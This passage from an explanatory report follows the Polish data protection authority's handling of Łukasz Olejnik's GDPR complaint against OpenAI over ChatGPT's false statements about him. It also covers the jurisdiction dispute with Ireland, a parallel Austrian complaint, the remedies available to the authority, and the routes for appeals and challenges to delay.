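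*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, criticises the ruling for creating a possible gap in enforcement. According to its summary, the DPC's competence comes from the Irish establishment, so it may not cover conduct that ended before the establishment existed. If so, the ruling removes the Garante's power without giving it to anyone else. The article uses the example of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could stop all of those cases by opening an EU establishment shortly before the first fine, even if the new lead authority could not punish its earlier conduct.

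The court has the better reading of the EDPB's conclusion, which refers to every pending proceeding and makes no exception for infringements that have ended. But the critics have some support in the EDPB's explanation. It wrote that an infringement must last for some time for the company to move during it, which suggests that it was not considering conduct that was already over. The opinion is guidance, not legislation, so the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

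The court also relied on the practice of other authorities, which it said had sent their OpenAI files to Ireland after February 2024. This cannot be true of all of them, because UODO's president still expected in May 2025 to decide Poland's ChatGPT case within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). A contributor to the Cross-Border Data Forum also recalled a call shortly after the Italian fine in which a representative of another, unnamed authority said its own decision on OpenAI was ready. The contributor wrote in 2026 that no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

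### Austria sent a similar complaint to Ireland

The Austrian authority, the DSB, took the opposite course from the Garante. noyb complained to the DSB on 29 April 2024 about inaccurate information from ChatGPT and the lack of access to personal data, which are also Olejnik's two main grievances. Unlike Olejnik, noyb filed after OpenAI had made the Irish company its EU establishment.

The DSB first tried to get the two sides to settle. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the DSB said in May 2024 that if they did not settle, it would send the complaint to Ireland, because OpenAI had its main establishment there. noyb asked it not to apply the one-stop-shop. In June, OpenAI replied to the person's access request, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. On 6 September the DSB said it considered that it did not have sole jurisdiction, and the complaint reached a complaint-handling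 unit at the DPC on 20 January 2025. noyb still listed it as pending in December 2025.

Olejnik's earlier filing date would not necessarily have kept his case in Poland, because the EDPB's test depends on when an authority makes its final decision. The Austrian case suggests that a transfer would not have brought him a quick answer either, since noyb's complaint took almost nine months to reach the Irish unit and was still there almost eleven months later.

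## What has the Polish authority done with the complaint?

UODO announced in September 2023 that it was handling Olejnik's complaint, and in May 2025 its president said a decision was weeks away. No report of a decision appears to have followed. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the case is still open, has ended without publicity or has moved to Ireland.

### The announcement of September 2023

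The Personal Data Protection Office (UODO) does not normally announce its investigations, according to CPO Magazine's *Another EU Investigation for ChatGPT Following Poland GDPR Complaint*, so it probably considered this one unusually important. In its statement of 20 September, UODO predicted difficult proceedings, because OpenAI was based outside the EU and even technology researchers did not yet fully understand ChatGPT.

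Jan Nowak, UODO's president at the time, said the office would ask OpenAI a number of questions. He added that these were not the first doubts about ChatGPT's compliance with European rules. His deputy, Jakub Groszkowski, said the allegations raised doubts about OpenAI's "systemic approach" to data protection. UODO planned to examine those doubts, paying particular attention to data protection by design.

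The announcement repeated Gawronski's allegations against OpenAI and was not a finding, though its wording could suggest one. Nowak said the case "involves the breach of a number of data protection provisions", and UODO wrote, without attributing the claim, that OpenAI had given Olejnik "evasive, misleading and, in addition, contradictory answers". UODO had apparently not questioned OpenAI yet, and Nowak mentioned the breaches as a reason for asking questions.

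Opening proceedings is not strong evidence about the merits either. Any complaint to UODO starts administrative proceedings, according to its annual report to parliament, *Sprawozdanie z działalności Prezesa Urzędu Ochrony Danych Osobowych w roku 2024* (2025). If the complaint meets the formal requirements, UODO first asks the organisation concerned for explanations and evidence. The questions Nowak promised were therefore the normal first step.

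### The letter of November 2023

*Letter to supplement the position of Mr. Łukasz Olejnik* (Gawronski, 24 November 2023) suggested questions for UODO to ask. The case number was DS.523.4800.2023.PR.SPI, and "DS" stands for UODO's complaints department. UODO also uses this prefix for complaints it passes to other countries' authorities, so the number does not show which authority would decide this one.

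Gawronski followed UODO's lead and put data protection by design first among the key issues. He also emphasised the correction of training data and the information that people should get about training. In line with Olejnik's interest in future protection over past violations, he wanted OpenAI to tell UODO:

- whether it had done an impact assessment for ChatGPT that covered the risk of false statements
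- how it handled people's rights to information, access and correction
- whether it had studied ways to correct data and tried to build one
- whether it had considered a correction module, output filters or machine unlearning
- whether it had a policy of telling people when and why it could not make a correction
- what it did on learning that ChatGPT had said something false about a person
- how it had built data protection into ChatGPT, and which documents showed this

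These are good questions because OpenAI's internal records should answer most of them. They also test its defence that no reliable method of correction existed. That defence is much weaker if OpenAI never looked for one.

Gawronski's example of a correction module was less apt. It was a feature in Google's Bard chatbot that let users check an answer against Google's search results. Such a feature can help a user notice a false paper title, but the chatbot may still generate the same title for the next person.

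He also proposed that UODO and OpenAI meet, with Olejnik and himself present, and that UODO ask Poland's consumer protection office for its opinion. He cited the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse to show that other regulators had similar concerns. The commissioner had sent OpenAI another 79 questions in October and doubted whether people could lawfully exercise their rights over ChatGPT's data at all. It is unclear whether UODO used Gawronski's questions or took up either proposal.

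### A new president and a promised decision

Mirosław Wróblewski became president of UODO on 26 January 2024, about three weeks before OpenAI's Irish company took over ChatGPT in Europe. He was willing to reverse his predecessor's positions. In 2020, for example, UODO had refused to investigate complaints about the transfer of some 30 million citizens' data to the Polish postal service for a planned postal election. Wróblewski withdrew UODO's court appeals in those cases and later fined the postal service. There is no indication that he changed course on OpenAI.

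The chapters on private companies and cross-border cases in UODO's annual report for 2024 do not mention OpenAI. This omission means little, because the chapters describe only a selection of cases. UODO did note an increase in complaints and cross-border cooperation concerning large language models.

The clearest sign of progress came on 20 May 2025, when Newman reported that Wróblewski had said OpenAI would learn in the coming weeks whether UODO had found a violation. Wróblewski was presumably referring to the investigation that Olejnik's complaint had started.

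There is little evidence from after May 2025, but it mostly suggests that UODO did not announce a decision against OpenAI. In *Dwa lata walki o świadomość ochrony danych*, a January 2026 interview for UODO's own bulletin, Witowski (2026) asked Wróblewski which cases from his first two years were especially important. Wróblewski talked about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook, banks' use of customer data and the privacy of judges, but not about OpenAI. He said these were just the first cases that came to mind, but a ruling against OpenAI would have been an obvious one to mention.

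In *RODO zabija rozwój AI?*, published in the Polish magazine *Wprost* in July 2026, Skowron wrote that UODO had been failing to cope with the errors of algorithms for three years. The timing fits Olejnik's complaint, but Skowron didn't name a case, and the remark doesn't show that the complaint is still pending.

UODO is very unlikely to have imposed a large fine on OpenAI in 2025 without anyone noticing. It issued 32 fines that year, totalling almost 64.5 million złoty (about €15 million), according to Poland Insight's *Poland’s Data Protection Authority Fines Organizations Nearly PLN 64.5m in 2025*. Grant Thornton's *Kto płaci za brak ochrony danych osobowych?* (2026) counted only 16 published decisions imposing fines, but those came to about 64 million złoty. Any unpublished fines must therefore have been small, and a large published fine on OpenAI would have been international news.

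Kukielska and Ochocki (2026) warn in *Stosowanie RODO w Polsce* that UODO may not have published every decision imposing a fine. A decision without a fine would be easier to miss, for example if UODO had reprimanded OpenAI, rejected the complaint or discontinued the proceedings.

### What UODO could order

Article 58 of the GDPR lets UODO demand any information it needs for an investigation, which would include OpenAI's impact assessment. If it finds a breach, it can choose from several measures:

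| Measure | What it could mean for Olejnik |
|---|---|
| Reprimand | UODO formally states that OpenAI broke the GDPR |
| Order to comply with a person's request | OpenAI has to answer his access request fully |
| Order to correct or erase data | OpenAI has to deal with the false statements about his work |
| Order to bring processing into compliance | OpenAI has to change how ChatGPT handles errors about people, by a deadline if UODO sets one |
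| Restriction or ban | OpenAI has to limit or stop some of its processing |
| Fine | OpenAI pays, in addition to or instead of the other measures |

A reprimand is the most common of these. UODO issued 1,670 decisions on complaints in 2024, with 555 reprimands and 321 orders. A reprimand alone would do little for Olejnik, who is interested in future protection. An order to change ChatGPT's procedures would suit him better.

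UODO has been fairly strict about correction in simpler cases. It reprimanded a company that kept sending letters to a woman's old address after she had twice asked it to correct the address. The company blamed an employee's oversight or a system error, but UODO held that technical faults could not affect people's rights and that the company should have checked that the correction worked. In another case, UODO found that a medical provider had breached the accuracy principle by keeping a patient's outdated middle name.

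Both organisations had a record they could edit, so these decisions don't settle what OpenAI must do when ChatGPT generates an error from scratch. But UODO's reasoning would make it harder for OpenAI to rely on technical difficulty alone.

UODO has also ruled on access to data in a case where a school refused to give a father its video recording of his child's accident, citing other people's privacy and its own rules. UODO ordered the school to provide a copy of the child's data after protecting the other people in the recording. OpenAI's training text also mixes one person's data with everyone else's, which under the same approach would justify redacting a copy but not refusing one. However, finding the data would be much harder for OpenAI than for the school.

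The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Grant Thornton notes. The 4% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, including OpenAI. This limit applies to breaches of the basic principles and of people's rights. For breaches of data protection by design, the limit is €10 million or 2%. A fine near the maximum would be unusual for UODO, whose fines in 2025 totalled about as much as the Italian fine on OpenAI that a court later annulled.

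UODO can also take temporary measures in Poland when another country's authority leads a case. In August 2024 it ordered Meta to stop showing advertisements, some using deepfakes, that gave false information about the businessman Rafał Brzoska and his wife, Omena Mensah. The order applied for three months, and UODO had passed the complaints to the Irish authority. Article 66 of the GDPR reserves this power for urgent cases in exceptional circumstances. Olejnik would struggle to show that a wrong paper title meets that test.

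### Appeals and delay

Either side could challenge a decision by UODO in the provincial administrative court in Warsaw, and then in Poland's Supreme Administrative Court. The courts review whether a decision is lawful and normally send a flawed case back to UODO instead of deciding it themselves. An appeal automatically suspends a fine, but a company has to ask for other orders to be suspended. Meta asked for this in the advertising case, but the Warsaw court refused in December 2024 because Meta had offered only general arguments and no evidence of serious harm. Meta dropped its court challenges after four defeats, according to Witowski's interview with Wróblewski.

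Olejnik could also go to court over a delay. Polish law gives an authority one month to decide a case, or two months if the case is especially complicated, not counting delays outside its control. Under Article 78 of the GDPR, a complainant can also sue if the authority does not report on the progress or outcome of the complaint within three months. In Poland he would first send UODO a formal reminder and then complain to the Warsaw court about inaction or excessive delay. The court can set a deadline and fine the authority.

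Complainants have a reasonable chance with this remedy. People filed 51 such cases against UODO in 2024 over its handling of complaints. Among the final judgments UODO received that year, the Warsaw court had found inaction or delay in 14 and rejected the claim in 16. The Supreme Administrative Court's judgments split four to four. It is unclear whether Olejnik has tried this remedy. He would gain less from it if UODO had sent the complaint to Ireland, because the Irish authority would then control the pace.

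Long waits are not unusual at UODO. Its decisions in 2024 included bank cases with file numbers from 2018, although some of these may have come back from the courts. It received 8,056 domestic complaints that year and closed 6,179 cases. The unit for private companies received 3,294 complaints, or about 150 for each of the 22 staff it had at the end of the year. The department for new technologies had six people. The number of complaints rose to almost 13,000 in 2025, according to UODO (2026).

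UODO attributes long proceedings to limited staff and a growing number of complaints. These may well have slowed Olejnik's case, which was also more technical than a dispute over a camera or an old address. But they are a poor explanation for the silence after May 2025, when Wróblewski expected to finish within weeks. A late disagreement over whether Poland or Ireland should decide the case would explain it better, though there is no direct evidence of one.
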